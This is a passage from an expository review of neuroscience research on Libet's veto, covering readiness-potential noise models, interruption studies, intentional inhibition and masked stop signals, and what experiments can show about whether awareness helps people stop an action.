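This sequence matters for how we read the duel. At first sight, the 200 ms limit is bad news for Libet. After the skin-stimulus correction, his students became aware of the urge 150 ms before the muscle acted, which would be 50 ms too late to stop. But the players' 200 ms included the time they needed to see the light and react to it, while someone who decides to stop without a signal doesn't have to see anything. If we subtract the 120 ms that passed before the frontal activity in the stop-signal task, the limit moves to:

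200 − 120 = 80 ms before muscle activity

That would leave 150 − 80 = 70 ms between awareness and the limit, not far from Libet's 100 ms. The estimate is rough because it combines a foot movement in one task with finger movements in another. It also assumes that a decision to stop needs no build-up of its own. Even so, the duel doesn't rule out a veto in the short time after a person becomes aware of an urge.

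### Noise that looks like a decision

Libet took the start of the RP as the moment the brain initiates the movement. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the slow rise may come from random fluctuations in brain activity, combined with the way researchers average their recordings.

Suppose someone has agreed to press a key but has no reason to prefer one moment to another. On this account, the agreement gives the motor system a weak, steady push towards moving. Some of the resulting activity constantly leaks away, and random noise raises and lowers it. When the activity happens to reach a threshold, the movement follows.

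Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, simulated this process. In each short time step Δt, the activity *x* changes by:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here *I* is the steady push, *k* sets how quickly activity leaks away, *c* sets the size of the noise, and ξ is a new random number at each step. Gavenas and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the activity would level off where the push and the leak balance:

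I / k = 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22

This level is below the threshold, so without noise the person would never move. With these values, noise typically moves the activity about 0.1 above or below that level, which is enough for it to reach the threshold eventually.

An RP is an average of recordings aligned at the moment of movement. In the model, every one of these recordings ends at the threshold, because movement happens only when activity reaches it. Activity changes gradually, so it must have been close to the threshold just before the end. A few seconds earlier it could have been at almost any level, and the average is near 0.22. The averaged curve therefore climbs smoothly towards the movement, even if no single recording contains a moment at which a climb began. Similarly, averaging the water level in a harbour before each time it spilled over the wall would show a steady rise, although the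 water had been going up and down all day, because the average would leave out all the times it rose and then fell back.

If this account is right, the closest thing to a decision is the crossing of the threshold, not the start of the RP. The crossing comes shortly before the movement, perhaps at about the time people report an urge. Libet's finding that the RP begins about 350 ms before the W-time would then not show that the brain decided before the person was aware of it. The conscious urge still might not start the movement, because the crossing could be unconscious, and in this model noise largely determines when it happens.

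Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe a version of this account with two thresholds. People experience an intention when activity reaches the first threshold, and they can no longer stop once it reaches the second. If the activity falls back below the first threshold before reaching the second, they don't move, and Shum and colleagues call this a veto. But noise alone could cause this fall, so the urges that Libet's students reported suppressing could have faded without any decision to stop.

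Other models also fit the shape of the RP. In one, activity rises at a constant rate from the start of each trial until it triggers the movement, and the rate varies from trial to trial. Like the noise account, this model has no special moment at which the brain decides, so Libet's interpretation would be in doubt even if the noise account were wrong.

The RP may be less relevant to important decisions. Liljenström cites experiments in which the RP preceded arbitrary choices but apparently not more deliberate ones. This would fit the noise account, since people with good reasons for a choice don't need random fluctuations to settle it. The email writer's decision to click may involve little or no RP.

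The duel also tested whether people could make themselves unpredictable by overriding the RP (Schultze-Kraft, 2016, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*). *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly by asking people to press a pedal 300 times, whenever they chose. After each press, a number on the screen showed how large their RP had just been, and they tried to find a mental strategy that would lower it. The team analysed data from 19 people, found no evidence that they could do this, and concluded that the RP might be an involuntary part of voluntary action. The result is unsurprising on the noise account, because a person can't move until the activity reaches the threshold. On either account, being unable to move without an RP is compatible with being able to stop after one has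 begun.

### How far to trust the W-time

Whether people have time to stop after becoming aware of an urge depends on when they become aware of it, and the W-time is a doubtful measure of that. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews more than a century of experiments with clocks like Libet's. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which makes their reports too late. In early experiments, people dated events too early when the pointer moved slowly and too late when it moved fast. People also report loud sounds as earlier than soft ones.

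This makes Libet's 50 ms correction less secure. If the error depends on how strong an event is, it may be different for a faint urge than for an electrical pulse to the hand. Han and colleagues also point out that the clock suits events that happen one after another at definite moments. An urge that builds gradually may not have a single starting time to report.

Events after a movement can also change the W-time. In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Lavazza (2016) describes an experiment by Lau and colleagues in which magnetic stimulation of a frontal motor area 200 ms after a movement led people to report an earlier intention. Banks and Isham played a tone 5 to 60 ms after each button press, which made people think they had pressed later than they had. The longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press. These results suggest that people infer the time of an intention partly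 from when they think they acted.

People can also be wrong about whether they made a decision. In a study by Kühn and Brass, people responded quickly to a letter, and sometimes a signal then let them choose whether to press or hold back. Some presses came so soon after the signal that they must have been failures to stop, yet people described them as decisions to go ahead. Someone who says they considered an urge and chose to act on it may therefore not have had time to consider it.

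An error of 50 ms is half of Libet's window for stopping an action, so we can't use the W-time to establish whether that window exists. But none of this shows that people become aware of an urge only after they act.

### Asking people before they move

Another method is to interrupt people at unpredictable times and ask about their intentions before they have acted. Matsuhashi and Hallett played tones while people made spontaneous movements. People had to stop if they were intending to move when they heard a tone, and ignore the tone otherwise. From when tones did and didn't prevent movements, the researchers estimated that people could detect an intention about 1,420 ms before moving. They put the point of no return at about 130 ms before movement, according to *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (2019). If both figures were right, people would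 have well over a second to veto an action.

Matsuhashi and Hallett suggested that people can notice weak preparation when prompted to look for it, but notice it unprompted only when it is stronger. The extra second may therefore be available only to someone already checking for an urge. Gavenas and colleagues add that the method assumes people can check instantly. If checking takes 300 ms, the estimate is 300 ms too early. Checking might also disturb the preparation.

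In some earlier studies, people who said they had been preparing to move showed an RP before the tone. Some of them may have been too close to moving to stop, and these late cases might have produced the whole effect. To avoid this problem, Gavenas and colleagues changed the instructions. They told their 24 participants to wait about three seconds and then press the spacebar whenever they felt like it. If participants heard a tone first, they always had to stop and then say whether they had been preparing to move.

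After the tone, people reported preparation on 27% of trials and no preparation on 40%, and were unsure on 9%. On the remaining 24%, they pressed within 200 ms of the tone, which the team counted as failures to stop. The EEG analysis covered the 20 people who had a visible RP. Failures to stop followed an RP much like the one before ordinary presses, but the activity before "yes" answers was about the same as before "no" answers. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.091, which means the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the team mixed the failures with the "yes" trials, an RP-like shift appeared, which may explain the earlier results.

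This counts against the idea that the start of the RP is the start of a conscious intention, at least in this task. It also counts against a simple version of Libet's model, in which people would answer "yes" once an unconscious decision had set off the RP. The team's simulations matched the data best when activity followed the noise account and people based their answers on whether that activity rose or fell just after the tone. But the data would look the same if the answers depended on something unrelated to the RP, so the match doesn't confirm this explanation. There were also few "yes" trials, about 20 per person, and comparing them with the failures to stop was inconclusive.

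*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, August 2026) reports a different result from a more natural task. Across two experiments, 51 people typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Sometimes a tone interrupted them between words, and they reported whether they had been about to type the next one. If so, they typed the word they had in mind.

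The closer people were to the expected time of the next word, the more often they said yes. "Yes" became as likely as "no" about 1,081 ms before that time in the first experiment and 1,295 ms in the second. EEG from 26 people in the second experiment showed stronger RP-like activity in the last second before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. There was also weaker evidence that the brain had already begun to prepare the hand that would type the first letter.

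| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Press the same key at any moment | Think of a word and type it |
| Question after the tone | Were you preparing to move? | Were you about to type your next word? |
| Responses people couldn't stop | Key presses within 200 ms, analysed separately | Words typed in place of an answer, left out |
| RP-like activity before "yes" | No stronger than before "no" | Stronger than before "no" |

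Both teams tried to exclude responses that people couldn't stop from the comparison, so such responses probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. In the spacebar task, people decided only when to press, and it may be hard to tell whether one is "preparing" to do that, whereas someone in the typing task who has thought of the word "giraffe" knows what they are about to type. But the activity before "yes" answers in the typing task might then reflect finding a word rather than preparing to move the fingers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. They also found that the activity before the tones was larger than the RP before uninterrupted typing, although it should have been smaller if the tones had just come at random points during that RP.

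Huang and colleagues also suggest a much earlier point of no return, 600 to 800 ms before typing. In a small number of trials, people typed something other than yes or no after the tone, often apparently the next word on their list. These key presses tended to come soon after the tone, and the team estimated the limit from how they were spread out in time. The figure is tentative and isn't directly comparable with the others.

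| Source of the estimate | How people stopped | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Libet | No signal; inferred from how the motor cortex works | 50 ms before muscle activity |
| Matsuhashi and Hallett | At a tone, if already intending to move | about 130 ms before movement |
| The 2016 duel | At a red light | about 200 ms before muscle activity |
| Huang and colleagues | At a tone, to answer a question | 600–800 ms before typing |

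A person typing quickly may have prepared a whole word, and switching from typing it to answering a question is harder than keeping one finger still. The longer limit may therefore reflect the difficulty of changing tasks as well as of stopping.

Typing a word is more like sending an email than flexing a wrist on a whim is, so the typing results may be a better guide to how early the writer could notice what they are about to do. In the first experiment, the average time of awareness was 1,081 ms before typing, which would leave 281 ms to stop even with the earliest limit of 800 ms. But Huang and colleagues had to estimate when each interrupted word would have begun, and the 95% confidence interval for awareness runs from 1,766 to 395 ms before typing. At the later end of that range, people would become aware of the intention after the 800 ms limit had passed.

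## Whether stopping has unconscious causes and needs awareness

Even if the email writer has time to hold back, the decision to do so may begin unconsciously, and the finger might stop without the writer being aware of any reason. Libet had no recordings of spontaneous vetoes, but researchers have since recorded brain activity before people choose to hold back, and have tested whether people stop in response to signals they cannot see.

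### Brain activity when people choose to stop

In most stopping experiments, people try to stop when they get a signal. In an fMRI study published in 2007, Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard let participants decide for themselves. Participants prepared an action and occasionally cancelled it at the last moment, which Brass and Haggard called "intentional inhibition", a term they coined according to *Grin and bear it!*. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu, 2017) reports that the dorsal fronto-median cortex, an area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, was more active when people held back than when they completed the action. *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states* notes that a similar region is active when gamblers decide to stop chasing their losses.

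The result doesn't show where the decision to stop came from. Blood oxygen changes too slowly to show whether the activity began before or after people became aware of deciding. Some participants may also have decided early not to act, in which case they had no prepared movement to stop.

Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, tried to deal with early decisions by getting people into the habit of acting. They scanned 24 adults who watched a marble roll down a ramp. If the marble turned green as it started to roll, they had to press a button quickly to save it from crashing. If it stayed white, they could press or let it roll. Three in five marbles turned green, so people had good reason to be ready to press.

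People let the white marble roll on 53% of trials, but the dorsal fronto-median cortex was no more active on those trials than when they chose to press. An effect in this area appeared only in a further analysis that used a more lenient statistical threshold and took account of how many green marbles had come just before. When people held back, the area was more active if the previous marble had also been white and less active after three green marbles in a row.

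If this area stopped actions, we would expect it to be most active when the urge to press was strongest, after a run of green marbles. Schel and colleagues suggest that the urge to act and the tendency to hold back suppress each other. A simpler explanation is that people who had not just been pressing were less prepared to press, and decided early not to. Schel and colleagues think people's behaviour in the task counts against early decisions, but accept that they can't rule them out without muscle recordings.

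The same people also did an ordinary stop-signal task. Many of the same regions were active when they stopped at a signal and when they chose to let the marble roll, including parts of the lateral frontal lobes and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which helps prepare movements. But much of this network was also active when people chose to press, so some of the overlap may have little to do with stopping. How quickly people could stop at a signal was not reliably related to how often they held back by choice (r = 0.18, p = 0.40).

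Zapparoli and colleagues combined the results of 15 brain-imaging studies of intentional action, only four of which were about whether to act. The peaks of activity from those four studies formed six small clusters of three to five peaks each. Two clusters were in the cingulate cortex, which lies next to the dorsal fronto-median cortex, and the others were in the lower frontal lobe, the insula, the thalamus and the putamen. Zapparoli and colleagues describe the literature as barely sufficient for statistical conclusions. They also searched a much larger database and found similar patterns in experiments where people simply respond to signals. They therefore suggest that intentions work by boosting activity in general-purpose regions for selecting and inhibiting actions.

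There is no well-established veto centre in the brain, though a veto doesn't need one. The marble experiment's behavioural results are more informative about where the choice to hold back comes from. The fewer green marbles people had just seen, the more often they let the white one roll, and this effect was much clearer statistically (p < 0.001) than the scanning result. The choice therefore depended partly on what had happened in the previous few seconds. The experiment didn't test whether people were aware of this influence.

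### Brain activity before a choice to delay

In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked directly for brain activity that comes before a choice to hold back. They studied brief delays instead of complete stops so that they had something to measure. Participants always pressed a key on free-choice trials, and the researchers used reaction times to judge whether they had held back first.

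Each trial began with a cross, followed by a grey warning circle. A coloured circle appeared 700 ms after the warning, and its colour told the person what to do. Fourteen people took part, and the EEG analysis covered 13 of them. Each did 560 trials:

| Instruction | Trials |
|---|---|
| Press as quickly as possible | 240 |
| Press after the shortest possible delay | 80 |
| Choose freely between these two | 160 |
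| Don't press | 80 |

Filevich and colleagues wanted people to be ready to press on every trial, so that delaying would mean holding back a prepared movement. So they made many trials call for a quick press, and paid people three pence for each instructed quick press that was faster than their average in the previous block.

While people wait between a warning and a cue, the EEG over the top of the head slowly becomes more negative. This shift, called the contingent negative variation (CNV), is usually larger when people go on to respond faster. Filevich and colleagues measured it in the last 150 ms before the coloured circle appeared, when participants could not yet know whether they would have a choice. On free-choice trials, the CNV was larger before quick presses than before delayed ones. On instructed trials, it was about the same before both, as one would expect if the instruction determined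 what people did.

| Time before the coloured circle | Quick vs delayed, free choice | Quick vs delayed, instructed | Is the difference larger for free choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 100 ms | p = 0.097 | p = 0.56 | p = 0.041 |
| 100 to 50 ms | p = 0.024 | p = 0.515 | p = 0.016 |
| 50 to 0 ms | p = 0.437 | p = 0.313 | p = 0.110 |

The paper's abstract gives these times "relative to action onset", but the methods and results sections place them before the coloured circle. This matters because brain activity 100 ms before a key press could be the result of a decision the person had already made, whereas activity 100 ms before the circle came before the person had been invited to choose.

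The statistical evidence is thin. The free-choice difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in only one of the three time windows (p = 0.024), and Filevich and colleagues did not correct for testing three. A simple correction would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017, and the difference would no longer be significant. A single test covering all three windows did find a larger difference for free choices than for instructed ones (p = 0.030), so the result doesn't depend entirely on picking the best window. But the study had only 13 participants, so it needs repeating.

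Filevich and colleagues did not ask participants what they had chosen on each trial, but counted the faster half of each person's free presses as choices to press at once and the slower half as choices to delay. Some slow presses may have been lapses of attention, which could also explain the smaller CNV before them. Filevich and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt this explanation. Quick and delayed presses differed by about 600 ms, far more than lapses usually cause. And when they split the instructed trials by reaction time in the same way, the CNV did not clearly differ between fast and slow presses. However, the free reaction times fell less clearly into two groups than the instructed ones did, so splitting them in half may have misclassified many choices.

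People might also have decided before the circle appeared, because the researchers had asked them to choose each option about half the time, which gave them a reason to plan ahead. However, free presses were about 90 ms slower than instructed ones, which suggests that people still had something to decide, and a statistical test found no pattern in anyone's sequence of choices. But a person can lean towards pressing without having decided to. If they felt this leaning, the CNV would reflect a conscious state. Filevich and colleagues call the earlier activity "presumably unconscious" but did not test this.

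Like the fMRI predictions, the CNV result may reflect only a slight bias. It is a difference between averages over many trials, which is compatible with a weak influence on each choice.

These delays differ from a veto most in how prepared people were. People delayed more often when the CNV was small, so they were probably less prepared to act on those trials and had less to hold back. The email writer, by contrast, has to stop a finger that is already moving towards the button. The delays may therefore not tell us much about how people stop when they are very ready to act.

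Filevich and colleagues conclude that "free won't may be no more free than free will", which seems reasonable for choices like these. They add that earlier brain activity may matter much less when people have a strong reason to choose one option. *Choosing not to act* notes a similar limit in a study of intentional inhibition, where nothing depended on whether people acted or held back.

Mele distinguished Libet's claim that unconscious processes influence a veto without determining it from his claim that a veto doesn't depend on them at all. The CNV result and the effect of earlier green marbles both count against the second claim, at least for choices that people have little reason to make one way or the other. Neither shows whether earlier events determine the choice. Libet could still hold that the conscious will adds something that earlier brain activity doesn't determine, but he could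 no longer say there is no evidence that choices to hold back have earlier causes.

### Similar activity in free and instructed choices

In November 2026, news reports such as Enikos' *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* (2026) ("The mystery of free will") described research on free and instructed choices as a challenge to established ideas about free will. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) reported this research in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*. They recorded EEG from 49 adults who were choosing balloons for an imaginary party. Some balloons had two colours, and participants chose the one they preferred. Others had one colour, which participants had to accept. In both cases, participants pressed the same key as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards.

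Free choices took longer than forced ones, averaging 1.10 seconds against 0.86. But none of the three brain signals that Fong and colleagues measured differed reliably between the two just before the key press. One signal, recorded over the back of the head, rose more steeply before faster decisions and reached about the same level regardless of speed. Researchers had already found this pattern when people judge what they see, and they take it to mean that evidence builds up until there is enough for a decision.

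If free choices build up in this way, they start forming before the moment of decision. It would be odd if choices to stop were an exception, but the experiment didn't test this, because nobody had to stop anything. It also didn't record when people became aware of their choice, and someone weighing pink against blue may be conscious of doing so throughout. The similarity between free and forced choices is less surprising than news reports suggest, since every decision ended in the same key press. The reasons for the decisions differed, and a free choice can still depend on a person's own preferences even if its last stage looks the same as that of a forced one.

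### Stopping at a signal nobody saw

Even if a decision to stop has unconscious causes, a person might still have to become aware of something before they can stop a movement. Simon van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues tested this with hidden stop signals in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*. Students pressed a left or right button according to the direction of an arrow. Shortly after the arrow, a word flashed up for 29 ms. The students had to hold back if the word was "STOP" and carry on if it was a neutral word such as "BLUF".

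On half of the trials, strings of random letters appeared both before and after the word. This technique, called masking, prevents people from seeing what comes between. On the other half, letters appeared only before the word, so it was easy to see. The students did not know there were hidden words. Nineteen took part, but van Gaal and colleagues excluded four who could tell the hidden words apart better than chance in a later test.

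| Word after the arrow | Responses withheld, session 1 | Responses withheld, session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible "STOP" | 54.22% | 54.47% |
| Hidden "STOP" | 2.83% | 0.14% |
| Hidden harmless word | 1.78% | 0.06% |
| Visible harmless word | 0.31% | 0.17% |

People stopped after 54% of visible signals partly because stop-signal tasks are usually designed so that people stop about half the time. Even so, they hardly ever stopped after hidden stop signals, and the small difference between these and the hidden harmless words could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.16).

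Hidden stop signals did slow people down. In the second session they delayed the slower half of responses by about 26 ms, compared with hidden harmless words. This is a small effect when the average response took about 520 ms, but the timing is revealing. The stop word came an average of 183 ms after the arrow, and people needed about 302 ms to stop at a visible one:

183 + 302 = 485 ms

A visible signal would therefore have come too late to stop most responses faster than about 485 ms. Hidden signals also had little effect on fast responses and a much larger effect on slow ones. This suggests that they started the same kind of stopping process as visible ones, but too weakly to complete it.

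It is hard to be certain that nobody saw the hidden words. When van Gaal and colleagues asked whether "STOP" had appeared, the 15 remaining students detected 99.6% of the visible signals and none of the hidden ones. In a stricter test, the students knew about the hidden words and had to say which of two had appeared. Each student scored close enough to 50% to count as guessing, but together they averaged 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error of that average is:

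2.6 / √15 ≈ 0.67 percentage points

The group therefore scored about 3.6 standard errors above chance, so at least some participants were picking up information about the words. They needn't have seen the words, because people can guess better than chance about things they report not seeing. Participants were also looking for the words in this test, which they had no reason to do in the main experiment. But these signals may not count as unconscious under the strictest definition, which requires that people can't guess them better than chance.

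Other experiments by van Gaal and his colleagues had slightly stronger results. In *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009), hidden stop words, compared with hidden control words, slowed people down and made them hold back slightly more often. In a 2008 experiment, people had to press a button when they saw a ring, unless a disc had come just before it. Discs they couldn't see sometimes stopped them completely and otherwise tended to slow them. Slowing is the more consistent finding, and complete stops are rare.

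Unseen and visible no-go signals also seem to involve the same brain areas. MindBlog (2010) quotes an fMRI study in which unseen no-go signals activated the pre-SMA and the inferior frontal cortex on both sides, areas that researchers associate with stopping at visible signals. The more active this network was, the more people slowed down. A frontal brain response is therefore not good evidence that someone stopped consciously.

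Hidden signals produce a reflex-like inhibition in some tasks: an unseen arrow first speeds up the response it points to and then, after about 100 ms, suppresses it. In *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action*, Sumner, Nachev and colleagues (2007) studied two patients with very small injuries to the medial frontal lobe and concluded that the injured areas are critical for this kind of unconscious, involuntary control. A sceptic might say that people in van Gaal and colleagues' task had simply acquired a reflex. Van Gaal and colleagues distinguish the two effects because, in their task, a word slowed people who had been following an instruction to stop at it, and it slowed them because of that instruction.

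The effect grew with practice, which gives the sceptic some support. But in *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the meaning of the hidden signals changed from trial to trial, so people couldn't rely on a fixed habit of stopping at one of them. Signals that currently meant "don't go" still produced a larger response over the front of the brain than signals that meant "go". According to Filevich and colleagues, unseen signals also altered brain responses associated with inhibition in another go/no-go experiment. Velmans, who had argued against Libet that a veto can begin before awareness, was one of the researchers who did this kind of work.

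### What awareness adds to stopping

Visible signals stopped people on about half of trials and hidden ones on almost none. This doesn't show that people need to be aware of a signal to stop completely, because masking a signal hides it and also cuts short the brain's processing of it, which weakens it. A weaker signal would be less effective even if awareness contributed nothing. The difference in signal strength could therefore have caused the differences in both stopping and awareness.

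The EEG recordings have a similar problem. Stop signals produce a negative peak in the EEG, the N2, and then a slower positive one, the P3. The N2 over the front of the head was nearly as large for hidden signals as for visible ones (2.30 and 2.72 microvolts). People with a larger N2 tended to slow down more at hidden signals and to stop faster at visible ones. Van Gaal and colleagues therefore think the N2 marks the start of inhibition, whether or not the person is aware of the signal. The P3 was only about a ninth as large for hidden signals as for visible ones (0.99 and 8.86 microvolts).

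The larger P3 for visible signals could reflect having stopped rather than having seen the signal, because the figures for visible signals come from trials on which people stopped, while those for hidden signals come from trials on which they pressed the button anyway. The difference therefore may not show that awareness is tied to the later stage of stopping. It would be fairer to compare visible and hidden signals on trials where people failed to stop.

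Awareness of the signal may matter more for what people do next. After failing to stop at a visible signal, students were slower on the next trial, by 27 ms in the first session and 15 ms in the second, but they did not reliably slow down after failing to stop at a hidden one. We would expect this if people have to notice a mistake before they can become more careful, although signal strength might again explain some of the difference. Similarly, an email writer who notices they nearly clicked "Send" can move the message to a drafts folder, while one who stopped without noticing would have no reason to.

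The hidden-signal experiments also relied on an earlier conscious step, because the students had understood the instruction to stop at the word "STOP" and agreed to follow it. The hidden word then triggered a response they had already adopted, much as an if-then plan can prompt an action without a fresh decision. A writer who has resolved never to answer the boss in anger might likewise hesitate at a cue they don't notice. But if the only reason to stop is a new one, such as suddenly remembering tomorrow's meeting, the writer has no prepared response for a hidden cue to trigger. Awareness may be more useful then, because it lets the writer weigh the new reason against other things they know.

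These experiments count against the idea that inhibition can begin only after a conscious decision to stop, but they don't show whether people can veto an urge they haven't noticed. Although van Gaal and colleagues hid the signal to stop, the students could still be fully aware that they were about to press a button. Libet's students, by contrast, had no signal and had to notice the urge itself.

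They also used signals to tell people what to do, so the slowing was not intentional inhibition. However, Filevich and colleagues cite evidence that unseen stimuli affect people's free decisions about which action to take. If such stimuli also affect decisions about whether to act, someone could hold back partly because of something they never saw and still feel that the choice was entirely their own.

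Asking people afterwards whether they chose to stop wouldn't settle the matter. Kühn and Brass's participants mistook some failures to stop for decisions to go ahead, and someone whose movement stopped for an unconscious reason could likewise wrongly remember choosing to stop.

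## What a veto experiment can show about consciousness

People often stop at visible signals and hardly ever at hidden ones, but the hidden signals were also weaker. Even if researchers ruled out signal strength as the explanation and showed that awareness helps people stop, they still wouldn't know whether the experience of noticing an urge stops the finger or whether the brain process that goes with the experience does so on its own.

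### An invented result

In a hypothetical experiment with invented figures, researchers can detect an urge to press a button whether or not the person notices it. Participants try not to press. The researchers record 200 urges, and participants notice half of them. They stop themselves on 80 of the 100 trials where they notice the urge, and on 50 of the 100 where they don't.

Suppose also that a certain brain process, N, occurs whenever people notice an urge and never occurs otherwise. At least three causal structures would produce these figures:

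1. The experience causes the stopping. N produces the experience of noticing the urge, and the experience raises the chance of stopping from 50% to 80%.
2. N causes both. It raises the chance of stopping from 50% to 80% and also produces the experience, which has no effect.
3. The experience is N. A single event raises the chance of stopping from 50% to 80%, and "the experience" and "N" are two names for it.

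N and the experience occur together on the same 100 trials and are both absent from the other 100. All three structures therefore predict:

P(stop | aware) = P(stop | N) = 80/100 = 0.8

P(stop | unaware) = P(stop | no N) = 50/100 = 0.5

With 20,000 trials the percentages would be more precise, but the three structures would still make the same predictions. Better timing wouldn't distinguish them either, because the experience can come before the stop in all three.

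### Designs that narrow the choice

Differences in alertness could also explain the same figures. Suppose people were alert on half of the trials and drowsy on the rest. When alert, they noticed 80 urges out of 100 and stopped 90% of the time. When drowsy, they noticed only 20 out of 100 and stopped 40% of the time.

| | Aware of the urge | Unaware of the urge |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | stopped on 72 of 80 trials | stopped on 18 of 20 trials |
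| Drowsy | stopped on 8 of 20 trials | stopped on 32 of 80 trials |
| Total | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The totals are the same as before, but noticing the urge makes no difference to stopping. Whether or not they notice it, alert people stop 90% of the time and drowsy people stop 40% of the time. Alertness makes people more likely both to notice the urge and to stop. Researchers could discover this by comparing aware and unaware trials on which people were equally alert. If people still stopped more often when aware, alertness could not be the whole explanation.

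Researchers could also prompt people on randomly chosen trials to watch for urges. Random choice would make the prompted and unprompted trials similar in alertness, on average. But the prompt might make people more careful about pressing as well as more aware of their urges, so a difference in stopping wouldn't necessarily come from awareness.

Either way, the researchers would need a good measure of awareness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes studies in which apparently unconscious perception disappeared when people could report a weak experience instead of having to choose between "seen" and "not seen". Some of the 100 "unaware" trials might likewise involve faint awareness. If so, and if awareness helps people stop, the true difference would be larger than 30 percentage points.

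### Matching performance while awareness differs

To find out what awareness of a signal adds, researchers need signals that people can identify equally well but are not equally aware of.

People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, come close to this. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess what is there better than chance. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, looked for a milder version in healthy people. They used masking so that people could identify targets equally well across conditions but reported seeing them more often in some conditions than in others. Brain scans linked this difference in reported awareness to activity in the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area in the frontal lobes.

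The finding is disputed. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment with a performance test free of response bias, and the effect disappeared. But FORRT's record of replications for *Relative blindsight in normal observers* lists one successful replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016.

*Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?* (Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau, 2015) tested whether greater awareness of a signal helps people hold back, using their confidence in what they had seen as a stand-in for awareness. Twenty-four students saw two overlapping striped patterns for 33 ms, one tilted left and the other right, with visual noise on top. They said which way the stronger pattern tilted, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

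How accurately people judge the tilt depends on how much the stronger pattern stands out from the weaker one and the noise. But earlier research had suggested that their confidence depends mainly on the strength of the pattern they choose. Koizumi and colleagues therefore strengthened both patterns relative to the noise to make people more confident without making them more accurate, adjusting the images for each student. Average confidence was 2.42 for the images with the stronger target pattern and 2.17 for the others, with no overall difference in accuracy.

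The same images then served as signals. One tilt meant "press as quickly as possible" and the other meant "don't press", with 200 trials of each. The team measured performance with *d*′, which shows how well people distinguish the two signals:

*d*′ = z(share of "press" trials with a press) − z(share of "don't press" trials with a press)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. To get a high *d*′, people must press at the right signal and hold back at the wrong one. For example, someone who presses on 84% of "press" trials and 16% of "don't press" trials has a *d*′ of about 2. Someone who presses on 93% and 31% of those trials, respectively, has about the same *d*′. The second person is more willing to press but no better at telling the signals apart.

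Students did not have a reliably higher *d*′ with the images that produced more confidence, but they were somewhat more willing to press in general (p = 0.03). Greater confidence may therefore have slightly encouraged action without helping people hold back when they should.

The team repeated the experiment with moving dots and 19 students, but this time the images that raised confidence also raised accuracy. After the team excluded the five students with the largest accuracy difference, confidence was 2.44 for one set of images and 2.40 for the other. Again *d*′ did not reliably improve, but such a small difference in confidence was unlikely to improve it.

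Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, used a similar method to study memory. Halving the contrast of both the striped pattern and the noise lowered the 15 participants' confidence without reliably changing their accuracy. When participants had to remember a pattern's tilt for seven seconds, their *d*′ was 1.32 for high-contrast patterns and 1.33 for low-contrast ones. The Bayes factor was 0.10, so the data were about ten times more likely if contrast had no effect than if it had the effect the team had specified. The evidence against an effect was much weaker when participants had to remember three patterns (Bayes factor 0.48).

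These results suggest that, at least in simple tasks, being more confident about what they have seen does little to help people act on it or remember it. The results are less informative about awareness, because confidence may change without any change in what people see. The philosopher David Rosenthal prefers to ask people directly what they saw. Koizumi and colleagues also measured confidence in separate blocks of trials, because asking for a rating would have interfered with fast responses. In the memory experiment, where people rated their confidence during the task, the ratings no longer differed reliably between high and low contrast.

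The experiment on holding back has two further limitations as a test of a veto. A student who pressed at the wrong signal might have misjudged the tilt rather than failed to stop. Also, the students' confidence was about a signal on a screen, while a conscious veto depends on awareness of an urge or of a decision to resist it. A closer test would compare equally strong urges that people noticed to different degrees.

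### Why the experience and its neural basis stay together

Suppose someone carried out that test perfectly and people still stopped more often when they were aware of the urge. The researchers could conclude that awareness, or something in the brain that goes with it, contributes to stopping, but they couldn't tell which.

Researchers could easily separate alertness from awareness because people were alert without noticing the urge on 20 trials, and those trials showed that noticing made no difference. To separate the experience from N in the same way, they would need trials with only one of the two. If the experience supervenes on N, or a law of nature ties them together, N never occurs without the experience. An experience without N would have to come from some other brain process, and the same problem would arise for that process.

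Researchers might seem to find such a trial if a scanner detected N in someone who sincerely reported no experience. An epiphenomenalist would probably conclude that N was only part of the neural basis, and that the missing part explained the missing experience. An identity theorist could say the same. The discovery would improve our knowledge of which brain process goes with awareness, but the same question would arise for the larger process.

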